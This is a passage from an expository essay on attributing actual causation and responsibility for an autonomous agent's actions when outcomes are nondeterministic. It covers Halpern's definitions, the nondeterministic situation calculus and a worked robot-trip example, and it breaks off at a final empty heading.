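# Attributing responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions when their outcomes are nondeterministic

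## Actual causes, and actions that can fail

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome that it brought about. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied it, and computer scientists have done so more recently, because questions of repair, compensation and punishment usually begin with what caused the damage. Actual causation is more difficult to analyze when a robot or other autonomous agent is involved. The agent chooses its action, but whether the action succeeds often depends on something the agent neither controls nor observes.

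*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2024) describes a small example. A robot starts at the first of four locations, sends a message, and then moves to the second, third and fourth locations in turn. Entering the second or third location may make the robot vulnerable or may leave it unharmed, and a vulnerable robot can no longer communicate. At the end of its trip the robot is vulnerable, and the log lists only its four actions, in order. Sending the message seems harmless, and so does the last move, since the fourth location is safe. But we can't tell from the log which of the other two moves went wrong. It also isn't entirely clear what it means for a move to go wrong when the robot carried it out exactly as intended.

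The claim that entering risky locations makes robots vulnerable is true, but it doesn't help the investigator, who wants to know about this robot on this trip. It is a claim of general causation, like "smoking causes lung cancer". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example of an actual-causation claim, that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year. The general claim can be true while the particular one is false, since David may have fallen ill for some other reason. An investigator also can't derive the particular claim from a general model without further work. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) points out that one can use a model of forest fires to work out what happens if lightning strikes, but not whether a given bolt counts as a cause of a given fire.

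### The but-for test

Courts use a simple test for actual causes: an event A caused an outcome B if B would not have occurred but for A. This reasoning is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently. Halpern traces most recent definitions of actual causation back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 work on counterfactuals. The test works in ordinary cases. Suppose that wet wood burns only if lightning strikes it and an arsonist also drops a lit match, and both happen. If either event had not happened, there would have been no fire, so both were causes.

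The but-for test can fail when a backup would have produced the same outcome. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Had Suzy not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though her rock broke the bottle. This is called preemption, where one event produces an outcome before another event that would have produced it. The same can happen with robots. Suppose a robot became vulnerable on entering the second location on its trip, but would otherwise have become vulnerable on entering the third. Even without the harm at the second location, it would have finished the trip vulnerable.

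Overdetermination, where two or more events occur that are each sufficient for the outcome, raises a different problem. Suppose a forest is so dry that either a match or a bolt of lightning would be enough to burn it down, and both occur. Removing either one alone would not prevent the fire, so neither passes the test, which implies that nothing caused the fire. A repaired test has to treat the match and the lightning alike, since they have equal claims to being causes, but still distinguish Suzy from Billy. This is hard because the two stories can both be briefly described as two events that were each enough for the outcome.

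### Structural causal models

Repairing the test requires an exact way to work out what would have happened otherwise. The usual tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a set of variables, each with an equation that specifies how its value depends on the others.

The forest fire example uses three variables: L for lightning, MD for "match dropped" and FF for "forest fire". Each is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. If the wood is dry, FF = max(L, MD), because either source is enough to start the fire. If the wood is wet, FF = min(L, MD), because the fire needs both. As in a computer program, the equality sign assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left. The assignment works in only one direction, so if a volcano sets the forest alight, FF becomes 1 but no lightning strikes as a result.

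L and MD also depend on factors the modeller may not want to describe, such as storm physics or the psychology of arson. Hidden (or "exogenous") variables represent these factors, and their values come from outside the model. A context is a full assignment of values to the hidden variables. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the context determines the values of all the other variables, and solving the equations in order gives those values.

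An intervention lets us calculate the but-for test. To find out what would have happened had the arsonist not dropped the match, we replace the equation for MD with MD = 0, keep the context and all other equations the same, and solve again. When lightning is present, the dry forest still burns but the wet one does not.

The equations already contain causal information, so using them to define causation may seem circular. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, replies that the equations express only the effects of interventions, which differ from actual causation, and that people agree on the equations in most examples. A more serious point is that every verdict is relative to a model. Two investigators can build closely related models of the same event and find that A caused B in one but not in the other. Halpern counts this as a merit because it moves the argument to which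 model better describes the world, which is what people in court argue about anyway. That may be a merit, but it also means that a careless modeller can miss a cause altogether. If the model of Sam's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, then smoking is not a cause of the cancer in that model.

### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in these terms in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in 2015, making it much simpler. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2015 version for its clarity and because checking a candidate cause takes less computation than under the original.

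Take a model M and a context u. Let X = x stand for one or more variables with the values they actually had, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both actually occurred.
2. There is some set W of other variables, with actual values w, and some alternative setting x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w removes the outcome. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
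3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The square brackets in the formula contain the interventions, and ¬φ means that φ does not occur. If W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so any individual event that passes that test is also an actual cause under the new definition. The third condition keeps unnecessary events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

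The most important part of the definition is the phrase "actual values". The 2001 definition let the investigator set the other variables to values they never had, which produced some odd causes. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires another gun, killing a prisoner. A's loading could count as a cause of the death, because the investigator could suppose that B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl added a clause in 2005 to rule this out. The 2015 version does not need that clause, because B did not fire and the investigator may hold B's conduct fixed only as it actually was.

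Now for the bottle. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering cannot separate Suzy from Billy, since its equation would be the dry-forest equation under other names. The model has to include what makes people pick Suzy, which is whose rock hit. So let ST and BT stand for "Suzy throws" and "Billy throws", SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and BS for "the bottle shatters". The equations are:

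- SH = ST
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise BS = 0

Both children throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. It follows that SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Suzy's throw and the shattering both occurred, so the first condition holds. If ST is set to 0 and nothing else is changed, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters, which is why the but-for test failed. Billy's rock did not hit, however, and if BH is held at its actual value of 0 while ST is set to 0, the bottle survives. The second condition therefore holds. Since the candidate is a single event, there is no smaller cause to check, and Suzy's throw is an actual cause.

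Billy's throw is not an actual cause of the bottle shattering. If Billy doesn't throw (BT = 0), Suzy's rock still hits, so the bottle still shatters. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change this, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle with those values.

In the dry forest, by contrast, removing the lightning leaves a fire whether or not one holds the match fixed, and the same goes for removing the match. Removing both prevents the fire. So the cause is the lightning and match together, and each is part of a cause. The philosopher Sander Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, follows Halpern's later suggestion to treat "part of a cause" as what people ordinarily mean by "cause", so that both events count as causes.

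This method requires us to imagine that Suzy never throws, Billy throws with perfect aim, and Billy's rock somehow misses. Halpern defends this by noting that people do explain the verdict in this way, by pointing out that Suzy's rock hit and Billy's did not. Still, the method has trouble with some cases, including one from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock that Halpern discusses. A bodyguard puts an antidote into a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so by the definition the antidote caused the survival. Yet without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern's remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are much less normal than what really happened, and an assassin who poisons coffee with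 no antidote in it contradicts the story. The remedy works here, but it depends on a judgement about normality that the equations do not contain.

Halpern does not claim to have proved the definition right, and knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. Beckers is more critical of testing definitions against examples, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. Beckers instead derives twelve definitions from an old idea in legal theory, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. One of the twelve is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition. Beckers prefers another, but the equivalence is some reassurance that Halpern's definition does more than fit a list of examples.

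### When the action can fail

In the bottle story, we assume both throws are perfectly accurate, so deciding to throw means hitting the bottle unless another rock gets there first. Real actions are seldom this reliable, and Khan and colleagues therefore divide each action into two parts. The agent action is what the agent decides to do. The environment reaction, which the agent doesn't control, determines how it turns out. An action execution is an agent action together with the reaction it met at a given time. (Khan and colleagues call it a "system action".) For the robot, "move to the second location" is an agent action, and "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" are the possible reactions. The robot cannot choose between them, and it may never learn which one occurred.

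If we distinguish the decision to act from the execution of the action, "the move caused the vulnerability" has two readings. "The move" may refer to the execution, in which the robot moved to the second location and became vulnerable there. That event certainly led to the outcome, but it includes something the robot did not do. "The move" may instead refer to the decision alone, which belongs wholly to the robot but could have ended harmlessly.

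Nondeterminism also undermines the counterfactual half of the test. Suppose the robot's choice set, the options open to it at that step, had contained one other move, also into a risky location. Even a complete log could not show whether the robot would have stayed safe had it made that move, because the environment never reacted to it. Ordinary structural models avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs of each equation uniquely determine its output, both in what happened and in what would have happened, as Beckers (2025) observes in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Fenton-Glynn (2016) likewise notes in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* that Halpern and Pearl designed their analysis for deterministic causation.

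One can keep the equations deterministic and put the environment's selection into a hidden variable, as Halpern prefers to do for lightning that does not always start a fire. Alternatively, *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets an equation return a set of possible values instead of one. An investigator who takes this second approach has to decide how strong the counterfactual should be. If the but-for test requires only that the outcome *might* have been absent under the alternative, the robot's move passes whenever the alternative had any chance of going well. If the test requires that the outcome *would* certainly have been absent, the move fails whenever the alternative had any chance of going badly. When both options are risky, the same move on the same trip is therefore a but-for cause on the weak reading but not on the strong one.

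In the bodyguard's case, the doubtful step was holding fixed a reaction to the action being tested. An investigator who removes the robot's move but keeps the environment's reaction to it is doing something similar, and needs to explain what the environment would then be reacting to.

Whether the environment can be a cause in such cases is a separate question from whether it can be to blame. The lightning was part of the cause of the forest fire, for example, but nobody blames lightning. Khan and colleagues mention the possibility of counting the environment's choices as causes and wonder whether it is reasonable to assign blame to nature, but they don't pursue the question.

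### Cause, responsibility, blame and accountability

People investigating an accident often treat four questions as one: what caused the outcome, who is responsible for it, who is to blame, and who must answer for it. The definitions above address only the first question.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsible". Causal responsibility means being a cause, and events can have it as well as people. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Legal liability exposes someone to punishment or to a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility requires causation, and also that the actor could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Suppose the robot had no other way to leave its starting point, and its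 map marked the second location as safe. Its move may well have been a cause of its becoming vulnerable, but neither of the other two conditions for moral responsibility is met.

Porter and colleagues hold that no AI system can be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. Even if they are right, a definition of responsibility that applies to machines could be useful. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) suggests that designers could use one to require a system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes.

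Blame depends on what the agent believed before it acted. Halpern illustrates this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, though none of them knows which. That marksman alone causes the prisoner's death, but all ten have the same degree of blame, one tenth. Halpern also describes a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The treatment was a cause of the death, but the doctor is perhaps not to blame. A court, however, may care less about what the doctor knew than about what the doctor should have known. In *Responsibility and blame* (2004), where Hana Chockler and Halpern first defined degrees of both, a marksman who is wrongly certain of having the live bullet has full blame and no responsibility.

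In a similar case, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. By Halpern's 2015 definition, only the first company caused the deaths, because the fish die whatever the second one does. Legally, the second company would typically count as a contributing cause. Halpern suggests that degrees of responsibility and blame are a better way to handle this, since a company that does not know how much the other is dumping can deserve some blame without having been a cause. That seems right, and it is a reason not to broaden the definition of cause to include everyone who behaved badly.

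The fourth question is about accountability, an arrangement under which someone must answer for an outcome. The word has no settled definition. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 different conceptions of it. They still find a common core, a relationship in which one party gives an account to another. The first party supplies information, then the two debate it, and finally the second party reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies much the same standard to AI and concludes that in too many cases present systems do not meet it, because nobody can question them, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them.

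The party held accountable for a harm need not be the one who caused it. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's wrongs. Conversely, a person can help cause an outcome without having to account for it. Cranefield and Oren repeat a story about a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and as a result the two meet and later marry.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent system can be accountable only if someone can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy records. The robot's log partly meets this requirement. An operator can use it to ask why the robot took that route, but not to establish what happened at each stop.

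Confusing what caused an outcome with who is liable for it does damage in both directions. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because of its association with blame and liability. Investigators who cannot speak of causes will find it harder to prevent the next incident, and Porter and colleagues think it better to remember that causing something is only one condition of being liable for it. Their example in the other direction is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Engineering failures were also well documented, but only the driver was held criminally liable.

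## Describing the case: what the agent could choose, what it did, and what the environment decided

The robot's log lists four actions, but a causal test also requires knowing what else the robot could have done at each step, how each of its moves could have turned out, and what can make a robot vulnerable. A structural causal model can represent some of this. But Khan and colleagues find it unclear how such models, even Beckers's nondeterministic ones, would represent the order of events or a property that something can gain and lose again. They instead use the situation calculus, a logic designed for reasoning about sequences of actions.

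### Actions, situations and axioms

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in the 1960s, and most current work uses a later version by Raymond Reiter. In this logic, every change results from a named action, and a situation is the history of the actions so far, much like a complete log. The constant S0 is the initial situation, before anyone has acted, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. If the robot sends a message and then moves, the result is do(move, do(message, S0)), which is read from the inside out. A robot that moves away and comes back is in the same place but a new situation, because its history is longer.

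Fluents are properties that can change from one situation to the next. For example, Vul(s) means that the robot is vulnerable in situation s. Each action has a precondition axiom, which specifies when the action is possible. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) gives the example of picking up an object, which is possible if the agent is not holding anything and the object is next to the agent and not heavy.

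It is harder to write down what an action does not change. Hofmann (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, gives the example of a robot that moves from the kitchen to the living room. Its location changes, but the objects on the dining table and the light in the hallway stay as they were. The frame problem is that a modeller could never finish writing a separate axiom for everything that each action leaves unchanged. Reiter solved it by writing one successor-state axiom for each fluent, which lists every way an action can make the fluent true or false. Otherwise, the fluent keeps its value. Bacchus and colleagues, for example, count an object as broken after an action if a robot has just dropped it and it was fragile, if a bomb has just exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

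The solution works only if the list is complete. An axiom that leaves out hard frost hides a cause, just as the lung-cancer model did by having no variable for smoking.

### Separating the action from the reaction

In the ordinary situation calculus, an action has only one possible result, because do(a, s) is a single situation. *The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2021) keeps this feature but changes what the logic counts as an action. In one example, a robot tries to take a block off a stack. The robot may end up holding the block, or the block may fall onto the table or stay where it was.

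The agent action is A(x), where x stands for details such as which block. Its execution with the reaction e is A(x, e), which has exactly one result. Only executions appear in the history. With this setup, Reiter's solution to the frame problem still works unchanged, as does everything else logicians have proved about the ordinary calculus.

There are now two kinds of precondition. Poss_ag(A(x), s) means that the agent can perform the action in situation s, and Poss(A(x, e), s) means that the execution with reaction e can occur there. Two requirements connect them:

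- Reaction independence: for every reaction e, if Poss(A(x, e), s), then Poss_ag(A(x), s).
- Reaction existence: if Poss_ag(A(x), s), then Poss(A(x, e), s) for at least one reaction e.

Independence means that whether the agent may act is settled before the environment reacts. Without it, some reaction might make possible an action that the agent was in no position to perform, such as moving along a road that isn't there. Existence means that the environment can't prevent the agent from acting at all. If the robot is able to try to lift the block, something has to happen when it tries, even if the block just stays put. Without this requirement, a failed attempt could be missing from the history, even though the agent made it.

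De Giacomo and Lespérance illustrate the calculus with an agent that starts at position 0 on a track. The action fwd moves it forward one or two positions, depending on the environment's reaction. The action bk1 moves it back exactly one, but is possible only if its position is above 0. After fwd, the agent is certainly at position 1 or 2, meaning that this holds for every reaction, and possibly at 2, meaning that this holds for at least one. Suppose that a log records the actions fwd, bk1, bk1 but not the reactions. We can still infer from the precondition of bk1 that fwd moved the agent two positions, because the second bk1 would have been impossible if fwd had moved it only one.

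### The robot's trip in full

Khan and colleagues call the robot's four locations I0, I1, I2 and I3, of which I1 and I2 are risky. *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains* (Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example and explicitly states that the locations form a line and that the robot can move between neighbours in either direction. The robot has two agent actions, move(i, j) and comm(i), where comm(i) sends a message from location i. The rest of the description follows, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and ≡ for "exactly when".

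What the robot can do:

- Poss_ag(move(i, j), s) ≡ At(i, s) ∧ Connected(i, j)
- Poss_ag(comm(i), s) ≡ ¬Vul(s) ∧ ¬Risky(i, s)

How the environment can react:

- To move(i, j): Vul or NotVul if j is risky, and only NotVul if it is not.
- To comm(i): only Succ, for success.

What changes after an execution a:

- At(j, do(a, s)) ≡ a was a move to j, or At(j, s) and a was not a move away from j
- Vul(do(a, s)) ≡ a was a move with the reaction Vul, or Vul(s)
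- Risky(i, do(a, s)) ≡ Risky(i, s)

How things stood at the start:

- ¬Vul(S0), At(I0, S0), and Risky(i, S0) ≡ i = I1 ∨ i = I2

Both of De Giacomo and Lespérance's requirements hold here. An execution is possible only if its agent action is, and every possible agent action has at least one reaction. The axiom for Vul includes no way to repair the robot, so once it is vulnerable it stays vulnerable, and its condition at the end of the trip doesn't show when the harm occurred. The action comm doesn't appear in any of the axioms for change, so in this model sending a message only lengthens the history.

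The description has two small gaps. Khan and colleagues write that the robot communicates from its current location, but the precondition for comm doesn't include the robot's location, so a robot at I0 could send a message from I3. The initial axioms also place the robot at I0 without ruling out that it is somewhere else as well. A human reader would assume it isn't, but a computer reasoning from the axioms would have to allow for a robot that starts at both I0 and I1 and can therefore reach I2 without first moving to I1. Both gaps are easy to close by adding At(i, s) to the precondition for comm and stating that the robot starts only at I0. The rest of the analysis assumes both repairs.

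### Choice sets and executed actions

The axioms determine what was open to each party at each step. The agent's choice set in situation s contains every agent action A(x) for which Poss_ag(A(x), s) holds. The environment's choice set contains every reaction e for which Poss(A(x, e), s) holds, given the action A(x) that the agent took. The executed action set contains the actions that the agent actually carried out, each with its time. Times are necessary because an agent can do the same thing twice. If the robot had gone back and forth between I1 and I2, "the move to I2" would not pick out a single event. For the trip in the log, the sets are:

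| Time | Robot at | Agent's choice set | Executed action | Environment's choice set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I0 | comm(I0), move(I0, I1) | comm(I0) | Succ |
| 1 | I0 | comm(I0), move(I0, I1) | move(I0, I1) | Vul, NotVul |
| 2 | I1 | move(I1, I0), move(I1, I2) | move(I1, I2) | Vul, NotVul |
| 3 | I2 | move(I2, I1), move(I2, I3) | move(I2, I3) | NotVul |

The agent's choice sets list the alternatives needed for a but-for test. At time 2, for instance, the robot could have gone back to I0, which is not risky, instead of going on to I2. An investigator must start from such options to determine whether the robot could have avoided the harm. When several agents are involved, one agent can also shrink another's choice set, and a measure called feasible action-space reduction is based on this.

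The environment's choice sets determine the possible courses of events. Two of the four actions have two possible reactions each, so the trip could have gone in four ways. In one of them the robot arrives unharmed, which contradicts what the investigator observed. In the other three, the robot became vulnerable on entering I1, or on entering I2, or the environment gave the reaction Vul both times, in which case the second one made no difference. If the robot had sent a message from I3 at the end, the precondition for comm would have ruled out all three. The number of courses doubles with every further risky move, so a trip with twenty risky moves has more than a million.

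It makes sense to look for causes only in the executed action set, because an action that nobody performed did not bring anything about, and in the situation calculus nothing changes without an action. The drawback is that an omission can't be a cause. If the robot should have sent a warning before leaving I0 but didn't, nothing in the set would represent the omission.

### Other ways to write down an unreliable action

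In Reiter's approach to the situation calculus, an action with an uncertain result is a collection of deterministic actions, from which nature picks one. *Practical Linear Value-approximation Techniques for First-order MDPs* (Sanner and Boutilier, 2012) applies this to a truck that drives from one city to another. The agent's action is drive, and nature turns it into either driveS, which succeeds, or driveF, which fails. Nature picks driveS with probability 0.6 if it is snowing in the city of origin and 0.9 otherwise. The successor-state axioms mention only nature's actions, so the truck changes its location after driveS and stays where it is after driveF.

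*An On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog Interpreter* (Soutchanski, 2001) treats an office robot in the same way. When the robot tries to reach a room, it either arrives or stops somewhere else, such as the hall. The robot can't execute either outcome itself, and it has to use its sensors to find out which one occurred.

Treating each outcome as a separate action is convenient for planning but awkward for an investigation. If the truck fails to arrive, the history contains driveF, and a test that draws its candidates from the history can return only driveF as a cause. But the agent could not have chosen driveF, and the action it did choose, drive, is not in the history. De Giacomo and Lespérance raise a similar complaint about coin flips. If flipHead and flipTail are two actions, the modeller has to add a separate mechanism to express that the agent can't tell them apart beforehand and only ever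 decides to flip. An investigator can still recover the agent's decision from a list of which outcomes belong to which action, but has to keep that list alongside the history. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) uses De Giacomo and Lespérance's notation and writes driving as drive(o, d, r), with an origin, a destination and a reaction, so the history shows the agent's decision whatever the reaction was.

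Bacchus and colleagues use a different encoding for what they call noisy actions. In their example, advance(x, y), x is the distance the robot tries to move and y is the distance it actually moves. A precondition keeps the difference between x and y below a fixed bound, and the robot's position changes by y. The robot can't tell advance(3.0, 3.2) from advance(3.0, 2.8), because it tried to move 3.0 metres both times. Belle (2020), in *Logic, Probability and Action*, describes how to add a normal distribution for the error, so that small errors are more likely than large ones.

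This is close to A(x, e), since the actual distance plays the role of the reaction. *Probabilistic situation calculus* (2001) had already divided an action into an input from the agent and a reaction from nature. Any of these would be an acceptable record for a causal analysis, and the noisy version is better when failure is a matter of degree, as when a robot overshoots a loading bay by twenty centimetres. De Giacomo and Lespérance add a systematic way to ask about the agent's options and the environment's reactions separately. For example, one can ask whether the robot could have done anything at I1 that would have kept it from further harm however the environment reacted. It could have gone back to I0. They point out that Bacchus and colleagues do not consider programs that leave the agent a choice between actions.

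The word "choice" can be misleading in this literature because it is used for both the agent and the environment. Sanner and Boutilier's "nature's choices" are driveS and driveF, which are outcomes. Reiter's expression choice(flip(c), a) likewise covers the possible outcomes once the agent has decided to flip the coin c. *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) includes choices by several agents, one of which is nature. A reader who mistakes the environment's possible reactions for the agent's options will conclude that the agent could have chosen to succeed.

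The word is also only a figure of speech when applied to the environment, and it doesn't imply that the world is random. Delgrande and Levesque (2013), in *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions*, think it is most useful to treat the world as deterministic, and they attribute nondeterminism to the limits of an agent's knowledge. One can accept this and still write A(x, e), treating the reaction as a kind of hidden variable.

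### How mistakes in the description show up later

Suppose the robot's map wrongly marks I1 as safe, and the modeller relies on the map. The environment's choice set for the first move then lacks the reaction Vul. Only two courses of events remain, and only one of them ends with a vulnerable robot, so the investigator will be certain that the harm occurred at I2, even though it may have occurred at I1. This mistake is harder to notice than leaving out Vul for both risky moves, which would leave no course of events that leads to the outcome. The definitions of Rostamigiv and colleagues would not apply in that case, since they require the outcome to be possible given the scenario.

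Something similar happens when the modeller overlooks a whole kind of event. According to the axioms, the robot can become vulnerable only by moving. If an attacker got into its software while it was standing still, the analysis would still attribute the vulnerability to a move. Soutchanski describes a robot that sets off from the point (0, 0) towards (2, 3), stops, and finds from its sensors that it is at (4, 4). The actions in its log can't explain this, but they are consistent with someone having carried it there. The discrepancy was detectable only because the robot had sensor readings as well as a log of its own actions.

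A second kind of mistake is to record a failure as though it were a different action. Delgrande and Levesque mention an agent that picks up a different object from the one it intended. Suppose it reaches for block A but picks up block B. If someone compiles the log from what was in the gripper afterwards, the entry will read pickup(B). The executed action set then contains a decision that the agent never made. Worse, pickup(A) looks like an option it passed up, although that is what it tried to do. The correct entry is pickup(A), with a reaction in which the gripper closes on B. The same mistake in the robot's case would be to list "move to I2 safely" and "move to I2 and become vulnerable" as two actions. That would falsely imply that the robot had a safe way into I2 and chose the harmful one.

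Modellers also have to decide whether to represent a failure as a reaction or rule it out in the precondition. *Reasoning about Actions II* (Sandewall, 2010) recommends narrowing the precondition if an action always fails from a given starting state, and treating the action as nondeterministic if it only sometimes fails. Khan and colleagues' treatment of communication fits this advice. Messages are subject to interference, but comm has no reaction for failure because its precondition excludes risky locations. This suits a planner, who has no use for an action that is bound to fail, but robots do attempt such actions. If the log showed that the robot had tried to send a message from I1, that history would be impossible under the model, and the investigator would have to loosen the precondition and add a reaction in which the message does not get through.

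Leaving an option out of the agent's choice set is harder to notice, because it changes neither the executed actions nor the possible courses of events. Suppose the modeller assumes that the robot can only move forwards. The model fits the log as well as before, and the same three courses of events lead to the outcome. But at I1 the robot's only option is now to go on to I2, so it seems to have had no way to avoid the second risk. The published model has a less obvious omission of this kind. It has no action for waiting, so at I0 the only alternative to entering I1 is to send another message.

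The modeller can also leave out options by describing actions too coarsely. Hofmann discusses a logistics robot whose camera needs several seconds to start, so the robot has to switch it on well before grasping anything. In a model where "grasp" is a single action, switching the camera on early is not an option. If the grasp then comes too late, the delay will appear as a reaction of the environment, even though the robot could have prevented it.

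## Finding the causes when the log records how each action turned out

Suppose the robot had been able to record how the environment reacted to each of its actions, and its log read as follows:

comm(I0, Succ), move(I0, I1, NotVul), move(I1, I2, Vul), move(I2, I3, NotVul)

This log allows only one course of events. The robot entered I1 unharmed, became vulnerable on entering I2, and was still vulnerable when it reached I3. We know when the harm occurred, but it doesn't follow that the move to I2 was the only cause, because the robot could make that move only because it had already moved to I1.

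### Working backwards from the outcome

Batusov and Soutchanski (2018), in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*, find causes by working backwards through the log. They start from a claim they take as self-evident, that an action is a cause of an outcome if it makes the outcome true and no later action in the log makes the outcome false again. Later papers call this action the primary cause. A log contains at most one primary cause of a given outcome, because the outcome can become true for good only once.

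The next step is to find what made the primary cause possible and effective. Batusov and Soutchanski do this by regression, which rewrites a question about the situation after an action as an equivalent question about the situation before it. For example, if someone drops a cup, it is broken afterward if and only if it was fragile or already broken before. They regress the outcome through the primary cause and add that action's precondition to get a condition that had to hold just before the action. They then treat this condition as a new outcome, cut off the log just before the action, and search again. The search ends at a condition that no action in the log brought about. The actions found along the way are the achievement causes, and they form a chain.

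Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance restated the idea in 2021, in the form that Khan and colleagues use. An action a′ is the primary cause of an outcome φ if φ was false just before a′ and true from just after a′ until the end of the log. An action is a cause of φ if it is the primary cause a′, or if it is a cause of the following condition in the part of the log before a′:

Poss(a′) ∧ After(a′, φ)

Poss(a′) means that a′ can occur, and After(a′, φ) means that φ would hold if it did. The definition is recursive, so whatever caused this condition may have indirect causes of its own. Khan and Lespérance wrote the definition for deterministic actions, but it also works for a complete log of nondeterministic ones, because an agent action together with its reaction has exactly one result.

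For the robot's log, the search goes as follows:

1. The robot is not vulnerable at the start or after the executions at times 0 and 1. It is vulnerable after the execution at time 2 and remains so. The primary cause is therefore move(I1, I2, Vul).
2. This execution is possible only if the robot is at I1, I1 and I2 are connected, and I2 is risky, since the reaction Vul occurs only in risky locations. Nothing more is needed to make it effective, because any move with the reaction Vul makes the robot vulnerable. The new outcome is At(I1) ∧ Connected(I1, I2) ∧ Risky(I2).
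3. The locations were connected and I2 was risky from the start. The robot was not at I1 until the execution at time 1 put it there. So move(I0, I1, NotVul) is the primary cause of the new outcome, and an indirect cause of the vulnerability.
4. To make that move, the robot had to be at I0, where it started. No earlier action put it there, so the search ends.

Only the second and third actions are causes. The first, sending the message, changed nothing that either move depended on, and the fourth, the last move, came when the robot was already vulnerable. Khan and colleagues also report this result, which strictly needs the added axiom that the robot starts only at I0.

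Khan and colleagues also prove a rule for updating the list of causes whenever the log gains an action. If the outcome was already true and the new action leaves it true, the list stays the same. If the new action makes the outcome true, the list consists of that action and whatever caused it to be possible and effective. An operator could therefore keep a running list during the trip. The list would be empty until time 2, when the operator would add both moves, and the move to I3 would not change it.

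### Outcomes that come and go

The robot's vulnerability is permanent, so its log never tests the requirement that the outcome must last. Khan and Soutchanski (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, use an example in which it matters. One hacker can take over any car at the same intersection by intercepting the signal from its key fob. Another can attack from anywhere, but only if the car's software is out of date. The log has seven actions:

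1. The remote hacker takes over the car.
2. The driver recovers it.
3. The driver installs a security patch.
4. The driver goes to the intersection where the first hacker is waiting.
5. That hacker takes over the car through the key fob.
6. The hacker erases the patch.
7. The remote hacker attacks again.

The car is hacked at the end, and the causes are the drive to the intersection and the key-fob attack. The remote attacks are not causes, because the driver had undone the first and the car was already hacked when the second came.

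The second remote attack was preempted, and the definition excludes it only because it came later. Batusov and Soutchanski treat the dry forest the same way, so whichever comes first, the match or the lightning, is a cause of the fire and the other is not. When a story doesn't specify the order, they consider every possible order. They show how to translate structural causal models into the situation calculus, and they prove that the results then agree with Halpern's 2015 definition. Under that definition, an event is a cause on its own exactly when it belongs to the chain in every order, and part of a cause exactly when it belongs to the chain in at least one. The match and the lightning each belong to the chain in some orders but not all, so each is part of a cause but not a cause on its own.

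Looking for the moment an outcome became true and stayed true can give odd results if the outcome can be true in several ways. Suppose we stop the robot's log after the third action and ask why the robot is in a risky location. It has been in one ever since it entered I1, so the primary cause is the move to I1, and the move to I2 isn't a cause at all, even though the robot is now at I2. Batusov and Soutchanski accept a similar result for a block that is moved onto a second block and then onto a third. They conclude that only the first move caused it to be on top of some block. This is defensible, since the second move made no difference to whether the outcome held. But an investigator who wants to know why the robot is at I2 should ask about I2 rather than about risky locations in general.

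### The missing counterfactual

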